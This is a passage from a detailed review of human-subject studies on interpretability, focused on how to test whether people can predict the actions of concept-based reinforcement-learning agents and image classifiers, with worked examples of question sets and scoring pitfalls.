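| Sliders and saliency maps, and used the sliders | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Furby and colleagues found that participants who saw concept values were more accurate than those who saw only the suggested move (p = 0.042). They also report that people who used the sliders were more accurate than those who didn't, though not significantly. Their summary figures show the opposite, with 83.3% for slider users and 84.7% for everyone else. These two figures were probably swapped, because no subgroup of slider users scored below 83.4%.

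The larger problem is that participants chose whether to use the sliders. With the inaccurate model and no saliency maps, people who used the sliders scored 8.6 points higher than people who had them but didn't use them. The users may have been keener, or already better at Blackjack. Comparing whole groups is safer, because participants did not choose whether they were given sliders. Each group's average must lie between the averages for its users and its non-users. With the accurate model, that puts both groups with sliders below 87%, while the group with concept values alone scored 91.0%. With the inaccurate model, the group with sliders and saliency maps did a little better than the group with concept values alone, and the group with only sliders could have done better or worse than the concept-values group. With about 13 people in a group, differences of this size could easily be due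 to chance, so there is no good evidence here that having sliders helped.

In dermatology, participants were right in 78.3% of cases, compared with 70% for the model alone. But nobody judged the photographs without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped participants.

A much larger test is more favourable to sliders. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants and 6,959 observations. Concept bottleneck models improved team accuracy compared with both unaided people and people helped by a model that isn't interpretable, but only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and participants actively interacted with the model. The second condition is encouraging for agents in simple environments, where anyone can see whether a door is open. However, this result is about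 team accuracy, not how well people can predict the model's behaviour.

### Better concept values, same answers

In automated intervention curves, a model's accuracy usually rises as a program corrects its concepts. Furby and colleagues had people change the concepts instead, and found that the concept values mostly became more accurate but the model's answers mostly did not. The dermatology model was about as accurate after one to three changes as before. The accurate Blackjack model got worse, slightly at first and then sharply. Only the inaccurate Blackjack model sometimes improved.

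Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models rely on different concepts to reach an answer. A doctor may correct the concepts that matter most to doctors, while the model's output depends on others. If so, interpretability suffers, because participants who reason from their own medical knowledge will mispredict the model.

There are at least three other explanations. First, many of the changes were exploratory, and participants who set a concept to a false value to see what happened were not trying to improve the answer. The accurate Blackjack model was already right 98.9% of the time, so exploratory changes could do little except lower its accuracy. Second, participants often left sliders at in-between values such as 0.6, and a model may respond unpredictably to these if they were rare in its training. Third, the models may have had concept leakage, in which case even setting a concept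 to its true value can remove information that the model was using.

A program could test these explanations by replaying the same cases with the concepts each person changed set to their exact true values. If the model's answers improved, the problem would be the values people chose. If they didn't, the model either gives those concepts little weight or depends on leakage. Rounding the concept values without correcting any would help to distinguish these two causes. Anyone who lets participants change an agent's concepts should record enough to run this replay and should ask participants beforehand what they expect each change to do, because only their predictions show whether they understand it.

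### Predicting a classifier's output

Several other studies, from 2021 to 2023, come closer to asking people for predictions. They used small image classifiers that are now well out of date, so their scores for particular explanation methods are mostly of historical interest. Their findings about people and how to test them remain more relevant. Unlike the studies of agents acting over time, none of them involves a sequence of actions.

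Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and tested whether they could learn to predict a classifier. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and they did this three times. Some also saw heatmaps while studying, which highlight the image regions that most influenced the classifier. Nobody saw heatmaps during the test, because an explanation that gives away the answer would produce perfect predictions without any understanding. The researchers scored each heatmap method by the ratio

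utility = P(correct prediction | studied with explanations) / P(correct prediction | studied without)

averaged over the three rounds. A ratio above 1 means that the explanations helped.

In one task, the classifier had to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to rely on the background. Half the images were ones it got wrong, so a participant who simply named the animal would have predicted the classifier's answer correctly only half the time. By the third round, people who had studied without heatmaps correctly predicted 62.9% of its answers, compared with 84.1% for those who had studied with the best heatmap method. Heatmaps helped less in a task with leaves from two plant families, and they didn't help with photographs of two kinds of fox.

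Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when the animals look alike because they show which parts of an image influence the classifier, but not which features of those parts it uses. For example, a heatmap can show that a fox's ears matter without showing which ear shape indicates which species. Named concepts could in principle supply this information, though the study didn't test them.

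The study also scored the same explanations with people and with an automated proxy, a comparison that work on concept-based agents still needs. The proxy was faithfulness, measured by how much the classifier's score drops when a program removes the pixels that the heatmap marks as important. More faithful heatmaps were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less so. This doesn't show that intervention curves would also fail to predict how useful explanations are to people, but it's a good reason not to assume that they would succeed.

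In some other studies, the same people work first without explanations and then with them, so practice alone could account for an improvement. Colin and colleagues avoided this by giving each condition to different people. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), which tested concept explanations of text classifiers, the same participants first classified 20 texts from each dataset unaided and then predicted the model's output for those texts with explanations.

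### When the answer is on the screen

People may fail to work out a model's answer even when an explanation contains everything they need. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies of 50 people each on four kinds of visual explanation. In some of the studies, participants saw an image with heatmaps for four unnamed classes and had to pick the class the model had chosen. One of the models, BagNet, always picks the class whose heatmap has the most total evidence, so participants only had to find that heatmap. On bird photographs, they succeeded 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, while guessing would have given 25%.

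BagNet is built so that its heatmaps accurately explain its decisions, just as a strict bottleneck contains everything its agent acts on. People still couldn't identify the answer from the heatmaps, probably because all four looked so similar. People may have the same problem with concept-based agents if the concepts support two actions almost equally.

ProtoTree, another of the models, classifies an image through a series of yes/no decisions about whether it contains something similar to a stored image patch. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they knew how such a tree works. Yet when they made the last two decisions themselves, they reached the right bird out of four only 33.8% of the time. Their ratings of how similar two patches were barely correlated with the model's (0.06). This is like understanding the key-and-door agent's table but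 choosing a different row than the agent does.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues presented such models differently from how they work, for example by hiding the similarity scores. This difference could explain some of the poor results. Any study that simplifies a model for its participants runs the same risk, including a study of an agent with too many concepts to show at once.

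In a separate task, Kim and colleagues showed participants one prediction at a time with its explanation and asked whether the prediction was correct. Participants accepted between 54% and 67% of the wrong predictions, depending on the model and the images. People tend to go along with a model that offers any kind of explanation, which is another reason not to treat agreement as understanding.

### Concepts without names

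In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked participants which features a classifier relied on. The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. They also made the animals' colour and block shape associated with species in the training images. By changing one attribute at a time, they found that the classifier responded consistently to legs, colour and shape, but not to background or posture. Participants then labelled each of these five attributes as relevant or irrelevant.

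The main study analysed responses from 192 of its 240 participants, excluding people whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstanding. Each person saw one of three displays. The baseline was a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's output, with no explanation, and people who saw it labelled 80.8% of the attributes correctly. The second display showed images changing gradually as the classifier's output moved from one species to the other. People who saw it got 84.5% right, which was not significantly better than the baseline. The third display showed concepts, and people who saw it got 32.2% right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

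This striking failure involved concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network's activations, not the named units of a bottleneck. Participants saw each concept as a row of images with highlighted regions. The highlights often covered the whole animal, so participants couldn't tell from them whether colour or shape mattered. The numbered clusters in *Prism*'s Go agent would probably cause similar trouble, but we can infer little from this result about named concepts such as "holding the key".

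The baseline group's score matters more for agents than for classifiers. People learned a lot just by looking at examples of what the classifier did. Participants will also learn from watching an agent play, so a study has to show that they predict its behavior better with concepts than after watching alone.

The task was also easier than counterfactual prediction in one respect, because participants only had to say whether an attribute mattered, not predict what changing it would do.

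### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how people cope with longer lists of concepts. They divided 125 online participants into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth saw example images instead. Participants in the concept groups looked at 10 photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and ticked the concepts they could see in each. The ticks updated a score for each of four possible scene types, and participants then picked the type they thought the model had chosen.

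| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Median time per image | Reported prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and were worse at spotting each one. For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often the program would get the model's answer right from the concepts people ticked. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated this using the scene type that scored highest given each participant's ticks, not the answer the participant picked. In the notation action = f(g(state)), people computed g and the program computed f. The researchers also used only photographs for which the explanation gives the model's actual answer when every tick is correct, which makes the concepts look more reliable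 than they would be in general.

For an agent, the experimenter will usually want the opposite arrangement, where the screen shows the concept values and the participant works out the action. Participants then don't have to recognise concepts in an image, but they do have to apply the rule. This study didn't test that second task, so a list of concepts short enough to check against a photograph might still be too long to reason with.

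The study is often cited for its upper limit of 32 concepts, which comes mainly from a question about preferences. Participants saw how well explanations of different lengths matched the model and chose one of five lengths. Eighty-two percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. This is a reasonable guide to how many concepts people will tolerate, and Furby and colleagues responded by putting their concepts in a scrolling list. But the study did not test whether people predict worse with 64 concepts than with 32.

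### When people are unsure of a concept

People who inspect a model's concepts don't always know the concepts' true values. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to describe two bird photographs each by giving probabilities for 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. Most people's confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well, partly because they correctly ruled out rare options like purple, but a few people's matched poorly. Overall, people gave probabilities that were too low for unlikely options and too high for likely ones.

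A program then substituted these probabilities for the model's own concept values. Some substitutions corrected wrong answers, while others made right answers wrong. Earlier bird data recorded confidence in words instead of probabilities, and the results depended heavily on which number the researchers used for "probably". Training a model on uncertain concept labels reduced the problem but did not solve it.

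This supports the idea that in-between slider values contributed to the disappointing results in dermatology, where even an expert may be unsure about a concept in a single photograph. The problem should be smaller for many agents. In a grid world, for example, a participant can see whether the door is open, and the experimenter can look up the answer. But the problem remains for concepts that require judgement, such as which opponent an agent playing tag should pursue. A participant who mispredicts that agent may have misunderstood its rule, or may only have given the concept a different value than the agent did.

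## Choosing what participants must predict

Participants in the classifier studies had only one thing to predict, because a classifier gives one answer per image. An agent keeps acting, so a study can ask about its next move, its next ten moves or the purpose of all of them, and also about what it would do if a concept were different. Suppose the key-and-door agent is holding the key and facing the shut door. Participants could get any of these questions:

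| Question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Action after a concept change | What would the agent do if "facing the door" were no? | Go to the door |
| Next action | What will it do now? | Open the door |
| Next several steps | What will it do now, and what after that? | Open the door, then go to the goal |
| Goal | What did its training reward? | Reaching the goal |
| Change behind an action | Which concept would have to change for it to fetch the key? | Holding the key |

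Gyevnar and Towers (2025) collect measures of this kind in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They call a measure objective if it scores what people do, such as the predictions they make, rather than what they report about themselves. Their collection covers every question in the table except the first, which is the most important question for a concept-based agent.

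### The action after a concept change

Participants can be asked to predict what the agent would do if one concept value were changed, which is a form of counterfactual prediction. In a strict bottleneck, the experimenter can find the correct answer by putting the changed values into f and reading off the most probable action. The environment doesn't have to run, so this works even for combinations of values that never come up in play.

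A correct answer shows that the person knows what f does with one combination, while correct answers across many combinations show that they know the rule or something close to it.

People can also be right by always predicting that the action will stay the same. This strategy would have worked for at least 85% of the slider changes that Furby and colleagues recorded. The key-and-door agent is more sensitive overall, though not to "facing the door". Its three concepts have eight combinations, so there are 24 ways to change a single concept, and 14 of them (58%) change the action.

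The names of the concepts can also reveal the answer. A participant who sees "door open" can guess that the agent will walk through the door without knowing anything about this agent. Names that lead people to the right prediction are part of what makes concepts useful. But if common sense always gives the right answer, the study can't show whether participants would notice an agent that uses its concepts in an unexpected way.

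There is little direct evidence on how well people can predict how an agent responds to its concepts. Of five recent studies that tested people with agents or explanations of them, two asked participants to predict the agent's next action, one its next few steps and one its goal, while the fifth had participants play the game themselves. Neither Furby and colleagues nor Sixt and colleagues asked how the agent responds to its concepts. For now, claims that people can predict this have to rest on answers to other questions. Studies with people are also uncommon in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL). *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 XRL papers, of which only 16 included one.

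### The next action

Gyevnar and Towers call forward prediction "next-action prediction". They like the question because it is easy to score and works in almost any environment. However, it becomes awkward when there are many possible actions, and people can often guess the answer. It also provides little information about an agent that needs hundreds of actions to finish its task. They suggest extending the question by asking for the next N actions or for the action the agent rates worst.

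A correct prediction shows that the person's idea of the agent matches what the agent does in that state. But common sense may be enough to predict correctly, since a well-trained agent usually makes the best move. People can also predict that the agent will repeat its last move, which is often correct while it is crossing a room.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people, mostly university students, to predict agents' actions in a simulated search-and-rescue task. An engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims in a grid of 20 rooms. Each agent has at most five possible actions, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time or slightly more. Participants watched an animation of the agent's moves, predicted the next one, read an explanation, and predicted again.

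The researchers had a language model write explanations from a decision path, the list of conditions that led a simplified copy of the agent to its action. They compared these explanations with those a language model wrote from examples of the agent's behaviour, those from a template that put the decision path into words, and those by a human expert.

Participants predicted better with the decision-path explanations than with no explanation, but the paper contradicts itself about how much better. It reports three odds ratios and assigns them to different comparisons in the main text and the appendix:

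| Decision-path explanations compared with | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.01 | 14.15 |
| Explanations based on examples | 14.15 | 18.14 |
| Template | 18.14 | 4.01 |

The appendix is probably right. The estimate behind 14.15 has the smallest standard error of the three, as one would expect from the comparison with no explanation, because participants gave about four times as many answers without an explanation as with any one kind. The difference matters to anyone who quotes the result. If people were right 40% of the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of 14.15 would raise this to about 90%, and one of 4.01 to about 73%.

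Participants always answered first without an explanation, so some of the improvement could come from thinking about the question twice. A second attempt can't explain all of it, because participants also had one with the example-based explanations and did far worse than with the decision-path explanations in both versions of the results. The study found no significant difference between the decision-path and human explanations (p = 0.455), but only 16 pairs of answers differed in correctness, which is too few to show that the two are equally good.

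The larger problem is that an explanation of the last action can reveal the next one. In one example that the researchers wrote for the language model to imitate, the engineer moves east because there is rubble two rooms to the east. A reader can tell from this that the next move is probably east again. The instructions also told participants to predict "based on the explanation provided". The study therefore shows that the explanations communicated what the agent was about to do, but not that participants could predict the agent's action in a new state without an explanation.

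The researchers also found that predictions can be right for the wrong reasons when GPT-4 makes them. One of their agents ignored victims and rubble and followed a fixed route. Given examples of its behaviour, GPT-4 predicted its next action 65% of the time but identified its strategy only 5% of the time. It identified the agent's north-south movement but not the reason for it. With the decision-path explanations, GPT-4 identified the strategy 80% of the time but predicted the next action only 40% of the time. These percentages seem to come from only 20 cases each, but a person could easily do well on one task and badly on the other too.

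In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave participants even more help. They trained a decision tree to copy an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Fifty participants each saw the tree and four game states, and had to infer the tree's action in each state. The game has nine actions, so guessing among all of them would be right 11% of the time. The main description of the study includes no comparison group without the tree.

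Participants only had to follow the tree to answer. Its inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. In one example, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so the tree chooses action 7. A person can answer correctly without knowing what any of the features mean. Qian and colleagues score answers against the tree, which doesn't always choose the agent's action, so an answer scored as correct can still be wrong about the agent.

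Showing participants a concept-based agent's complete rule would avoid the second problem, since f is the agent's actual rule and not a copy. The study would still test whether people can look up an answer, which is worth knowing if the people who work with the agent will always have the rule in front of them. Otherwise, participants should study the rule first and then predict without it.

### The next several steps

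Predicting a course of behaviour is harder than predicting one action, because each action changes the state in which the agent chooses the next. A participant who knows f perfectly still has to work out how the environment will respond and what values the concept predictor will then produce. Errors also accumulate. If they are independent, someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will get five in a row right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

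Concept changes make this harder. Suppose again that the key-and-door agent is holding the key and facing the shut door, and that "door open" becomes yes. The agent's first action is to head for the goal, but what happens next depends on how the change came about:

- If the experimenter changes the value for one step only, the agent bumps into the door, registers that it is shut, and opens it.
- If the experimenter keeps the value at yes, the agent goes on walking into the door.
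- If someone really opens the door, the agent walks through and reaches the goal.

When asking about several steps, the experimenter therefore has to specify the kind of change. To find the correct answer, the experimenter has to run the agent in the environment. If the agent picks actions at random or the obstacles move unpredictably, it takes more than one run to find out how often each outcome occurs.

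Qian and colleagues' results for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, show that a model can match most of an agent's actions and still perform very differently over a whole game. They trained several simple models to copy the same agent. The decision tree chose the agent's action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its reward. A logistic regression agreed with the agent less often, in 73.0% of states, yet earned 198.4% of its reward. A person who predicts most of the agent's actions could likewise be wrong about how the landing will go.

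Asking participants to predict more than one step can also show whether they have confused two similar agents. In the search-and-rescue task, one engineer explores every room before clearing any rubble, and another clears rubble as soon as it finds some. In some states both engineers make the same first move and differ only on the second, so a participant who has confused them will get only the second move wrong.

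In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) asked people to predict what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two players build units and fight. Their explanations are diagrams of how the numbers of different units affect one another. For example, an arrow might show that having more ranged units tends to reduce the number of enemy heavy units. The eight participants were experienced strategy game players, averaging more than 1,000 hours of play.

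Each expert answered different questions in two conditions. In one, they saw the diagram for the current state. In the other, they saw SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the agent's decision, and could look back at earlier states. They answered eight out of eight questions correctly with the diagrams and four out of eight without them. Whether four is a poor score depends on the number of answer options. Guessing would produce four correct answers on average if each question had two options, and two if each had four.

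The researchers call this evidence exploratory, and it is weak even for exploratory evidence. If each expert answered one question per condition, as the totals suggest, four experts did better with the diagram and none did worse. Even if the condition made no difference to how well experts did, a split at least this one-sided would happen one time in eight. The conditions also differed in more than the diagram, since only the experts without it could look back. An expert may also predict the outcome of a battle without knowing how the agent chooses its actions, because the outcome depends on both players and on the rules of the game.

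For an agent that picks single moves, it may be better to ask participants what it will achieve next than to ask them to list its moves. Gyevnar and Towers call this sub-goal prediction. They expect it to be more informative about long tasks, but warn that sub-goals have no agreed definition, so researchers may have to label states by hand. Labelling is easy in DoorKey because picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal are separate events. The experimenter can ask which will happen next and check the answer by letting the agent play.

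### The goal

Researchers can train several agents in the same environment with different reward functions and ask participants which goal a given agent is pursuing. The agent's reward function determines the correct answer. Gyevnar and Towers point out a drawback, which is that researchers must design several reward functions and train an agent on each.

Towers and colleagues did this with Ms. Pac-Man. They trained one agent to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. They recruited 100 people online. Each person answered 16 questions, four with each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

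People did best when they saw a video of the agent acting in a similar situation, getting 53.0% correct. They got 34.9% right with a summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, 28.7% with a sentence stating its next action, and 22.5% with a saliency map.

The study had no group without explanations, but its design partly made up for this. Every screenshot appeared equally often with each of the four agents, so the screenshot alone couldn't reveal the goal. Someone who saw only the screenshots would have averaged 25% accuracy.

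Some correct answers had little to do with understanding. Only the agent that tried to lose a life expected negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the minus sign could identify it. People who read the reward summaries correctly identified this agent 50.5% of the time and the others close to 25% of the time. With the next-action sentences, people correctly identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they also chose "survive" more than any other answer, in 144 of 400 cases.

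The video's advantage is more convincing, since accuracy was well above 25% for every goal. But a video mostly shows behaviour, so a participant who sees Ms. Pac-Man chasing a ghost can name the goal without knowing what the agent responds to in the maze.

Knowing an agent's next action also helps people little in identifying its goal. Participants who read the next-action sentences knew that action for certain, but they identified the goal only slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

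Knowing an agent's goal doesn't tell people how it uses its concepts, because two agents with the same goal can rely on different concepts. In most studies of concept-based agents, the experimenter will tell participants the goal. Asking participants to identify the goal is more useful when the concern is that an agent has learned to pursue the wrong one. The experimenter could then train a second agent with the same concepts and a different reward, and test whether people can tell the two apart from their concept values and actions.

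### Which change would produce a given action

For the reverse question, participants start with an action and look for the change that would lead to it. Gyevnar and Towers describe two versions, in which the participant finds a change that makes the agent either do something different or take a particular action. Participants can pick a change from a list or edit the state in an interactive display. This question suits people who will have to correct or redirect an agent, because they know what they want it to do and need to find out how to make it do that.

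Asking participants which concept to change so that the agent does something else can be far too easy. When the key-and-door agent is about to open the door, changing any of its three concepts makes it do something else, so every guess is right. If participants are asked how to make it fetch the key, only one of the single-concept changes is correct.

With more concepts, there may be many correct answers, and the experimenter can ask for the smallest change that works. Gyevnar and Towers warn that checking whether a change is the smallest takes a lot of computation, but it may not for a concept-based agent. Raman and colleagues use 44 yes/no concepts for their key-and-door grid, which gives 14,234 ways to change one, two or three values, and a computer can run a small f on all of them quickly. Many of these combinations describe impossible situations, such as a key in two places, so the experimenter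 would have to decide whether to allow them.

A correct answer shows that the person knows one change that would make the agent act differently, but not that they know what the other changes would do. They may also have reached the answer by elimination, or by matching words, since "go to the goal" seems to belong with "door open". Some explanations already contain the answer, because they describe what would have had to be different for the agent to act otherwise.

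### Which questions to use

A study of whether concepts make an agent interpretable should mainly ask participants to predict the agent's action after a concept change. This is the only question in the table that directly tests whether people know how the agent's action depends on a given concept value. It also has an exact answer that is very easy to compute.

Next-action questions are worth adding because they help explain why participants predict the effects of concept changes badly. Participants who still predict ordinary play well have probably learned the agent's habits or are relying on common sense. If they predict both badly, the concepts may be too numerous or the rule too complicated.

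Asking participants to predict several steps is worth the extra work if people will supervise the agent over whole episodes, where a wrong first action matters less than what it leads to. The experimenter should also ask about the first action, to tell whether a participant misunderstood the agent or only misjudged the environment.

### Playing well after seeing explanations

Gyevnar and Towers also list measures for people who work alongside agents, such as how well a team completes its task and how often its members get in each other's way. Like the team accuracy that Furby and colleagues measured, these don't show whether people understand the agent.

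*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) used a measure of this kind to test concept-based explanations in Connect 4 and Lunar Lander. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert player, and then played three more. The expert was a trained agent, though the researchers didn't tell participants this. In Connect 4, players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four, so an explanation might be that a move blocks the opponent from winning or helps to control the centre.

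In Connect 4, the researchers divided 75 people into five groups of 15. Average scores rose by 0.215 in the group that saw the concept-based explanations. They fell slightly in the groups that saw no explanation (by 0.039), only the expert's next move (0.041), or the move with its estimated value (0.104). In Lunar Lander, with 105 people in seven groups of 15, the same kind of explanation raised scores significantly only when the researchers both left out the less urgent concepts and merged explanations that repeated from step to step. Showing participants every concept value at every step may therefore not help them.

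However, nobody in this study had to predict what the agent would do. Participants could have learned about Connect 4 from the explanations without learning anything about how the agent chooses its moves, especially as a separate model matched the concepts to the moves. The scoring also favoured the concept-based explanations. A move earned one point for making three in a row, one for controlling the centre and five for blocking a win, and the explanations named these same concepts. Participants may have improved partly because they had learned what earned points.

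### What ratings are good for

Ratings of clarity, confidence or trust take less effort to collect than predictions, and researchers often use them instead. Several of these studies collected ratings as well as objective scores, so it is possible to compare them. For the goal study, the comparison looks like this:

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident or very confident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
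|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 56.8% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 36.7% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 27.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 23.9% | 3.23 |

Participants said they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, although their accuracy was 24 points lower with the sentences. They found the reward summaries hardest to understand, but their accuracy with them was second highest. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Across all four kinds of explanation, participants were confident or very confident in 859 of 1,600 answers and got 38% of those right, compared with 31% of the rest.

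In the search-and-rescue study, people predicted far better with the decision-path explanations than with those based on examples, but they showed no significant preference for them. They did prefer the human expert's explanations, which didn't lead to significantly better predictions. In interviews, some participants said they had liked an explanation at least as much as its rival, even though they knew it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it might have been valid for a different agent. In both games that Das and colleagues studied, people in every group tended to believe they had improved, including the groups whose scores had not risen.

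These results make sense if people rate how easily they can follow an explanation. They can judge that for themselves, but they can't tell whether the explanation has given them the right idea of the agent until they test that idea against what the agent does. So an explanation that is plausible and easy to follow will get good ratings even if it is wrong.

Ratings are still worth collecting alongside predictions. Gyevnar and Towers suggest using them to find out whether people would be willing to adopt a system and whether their confidence matches their accuracy. The second use is particularly valuable because people who predict an agent badly are probably less likely to check before relying on it if they are confident in their predictions. A study can measure how well confidence matches accuracy by asking for a confidence rating with every prediction, as Towers and colleagues did, instead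 of a single rating at the end.

Comments and low ratings can also reveal problems with the study itself. Some participants in the goal study wrote that the explanations or the task had confused them, and the researchers said they would spend more time on the descriptions if they ran it again. In the CausalXRL study, a diagram showed two kinds of unit each reducing the other, which puzzled one expert until the experimenter helped the expert read it as a trade-off. A wrong prediction alone wouldn't have shown what confused these participants.

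Response times are also easy to record, but Gyevnar and Towers describe them as very noisy. Towers and colleagues compared the times for correct and incorrect answers for each of four kinds of explanation, and found a significant difference only for the next-action sentences, where correct answers took longer (p = 0.029). With four tests, there is about a 19% chance of at least one result below 0.05 even if time and accuracy are unrelated. Long times may still help to identify a screen that takes too much effort to read, and very short times may help to identify a participant who isn't reading it.

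## Building the test questions and the comparison groups

The key-and-door agent is small enough that an experimenter can write its whole question set by hand. Suppose participants have watched it play with its three concept values displayed beside the grid. A question about a concept change could then look like this:

| Part of the screen | What the participant sees |
|---|---|
| Picture | The agent holds the key and faces the shut door |
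| What the agent registers | Holding the key: yes. Facing the door: yes. Door open: no |
| What it does now | Open the door |
| Question | Suppose the agent registered "facing the door" as no and its other two values stayed the same. What would it do? |
| Answers to choose from | Fetch the key, go to the door, open the door, go to the goal |
| Confidence | 1 (guessing) to 5 (certain) |

The correct answer is "go to the door". The question uses the word "registered" because only the agent's value changes, not the room. The screen shows the current action so that participants don't get the question wrong just because they misjudged where the agent started.

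Eight questions of this kind make a reasonable small set:

| Holding the key | Facing the door | Door open | Action now | Change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | fetch the key | facing the door → yes | fetch the key |
| no | yes | no | fetch the key | facing the door → no | fetch the key |
| yes | no | yes | go to the goal | holding the key → no | go to the goal |
| yes | yes | yes | go to the goal | holding the key → no | go to the goal |
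| yes | yes | no | open the door | facing the door → no | go to the door |
| no | yes | no | fetch the key | holding the key → yes | open the door |
| yes | no | no | go to the door | holding the key → no | fetch the key |
| yes | no | no | go to the door | door open → yes | go to the goal |

Half of the changes alter the agent's action, and some matter in one state but not in another. For example, losing the key sends the agent back for it while the door is shut, but makes no difference once the door is open. Including both cases separates participants who know when the key matters from those who only know that it matters. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) recommends a similar pairing for testing AI systems, with some changes that should affect behaviour and some that shouldn't.

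For a real agent, the correct answers should come from running f, not from a table of what the agent ought to do. It also makes sense to leave out states where f gives two actions nearly equal probability, since nobody could reliably predict the agent's action in them. But leaving them out makes the agent look more predictable than it is, so the experimenter should report how many were left out.

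### Testing on new states

An explanation can give away the answer to the question it accompanies. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that LIME, a method that lists the features with the most influence on a prediction, also displays the model's predicted probability, so anyone who reads it knows the answer. They found three earlier studies that tested people on the same items that had been explained to them. They instead explained one set of items and tested forward prediction on another. Under the instructions in *VisionLogic* (2025), participants likewise see images with explanations during training and only images during the test.

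For an agent, this means taking the study material and the test questions from different episodes with different layouts. Changing the layout may not be enough, because the key-and-door agent has only eight combinations of concept values, and a participant who has seen them all could answer from memory. The experimenter can prevent this by leaving a combination out of the study material, such as facing the shut door without the key. A participant who understands that the agent needs the key first can still predict that it will fetch the key.

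The test screen should be the same for every group, including groups that never saw a concept value while studying. But those groups would learn from a question about "door open" that the agent keeps track of the door. Asking all the ordinary next-action questions before any question about a concept change limits the effect of this hint. Participants also need to know what each concept means, for instance whether "facing the door" includes facing it from across the room. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes experiments in which every participant had an on-screen dictionary of the terms, so that nobody had an advantage from already knowing them.

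### Guesses that score well

A participant can do well on a badly chosen question set without understanding anything, for example by always giving the most common answer. Of the 24 possible changes to a single concept of the key-and-door agent, 12 lead to "go to the goal", so always giving that answer would be right half the time. In the set of eight questions, no action is correct more than three times. An agent that picks single moves may spend most of an episode walking straight ahead. In that case, the experimenter should choose similar numbers of states for each action instead of sampling states from play.

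Participants can also score well without understanding the explanation by always answering that nothing will change. If only 15% of concept changes alter the agent's action, that answer is right 85% of the time. Such low rates are common. In the block-animal study by Sixt and colleagues, changing an animal's colour altered the classifier's answer in 7.1% of cases and changing its block shape did so in 3.9%, although both attributes were relevant to the classifier. Hase and Bansal chose their changes so that each had a 50% chance of leaving the model's answer the same, and checked before the test that participants understood this.

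Suppose one participant correctly predicts 60% of the changes that alter the action and 90% of those that don't. If 15% of changes naturally alter the action, this participant scores 85.5% (0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 90%), almost the same as the 85% scored by someone who always answers "same action". With equal numbers of each kind of change, the participant scores 75% and the person who always answers "same action" scores 50%. The balanced score is a better test of understanding, but it doesn't estimate how often the participant would be right in ordinary use. Reporting results separately for the two kinds of question lets readers calculate either score.

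Balancing also changes the score a participant can get by guessing. The example question offers four answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but always choosing the current action would score 50% on the set of eight. The experimenter should compare scores with 50%.

Participants may also predict the best move instead of the agent's move. In the set of eight, the two are hard to tell apart because the agent acts sensibly given its values. They differ when the concept predictor makes a mistake, such as registering a shut door as open. An accurate agent rarely makes such mistakes, so the experimenter has to look for states where they occur. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions for each class, so participants couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

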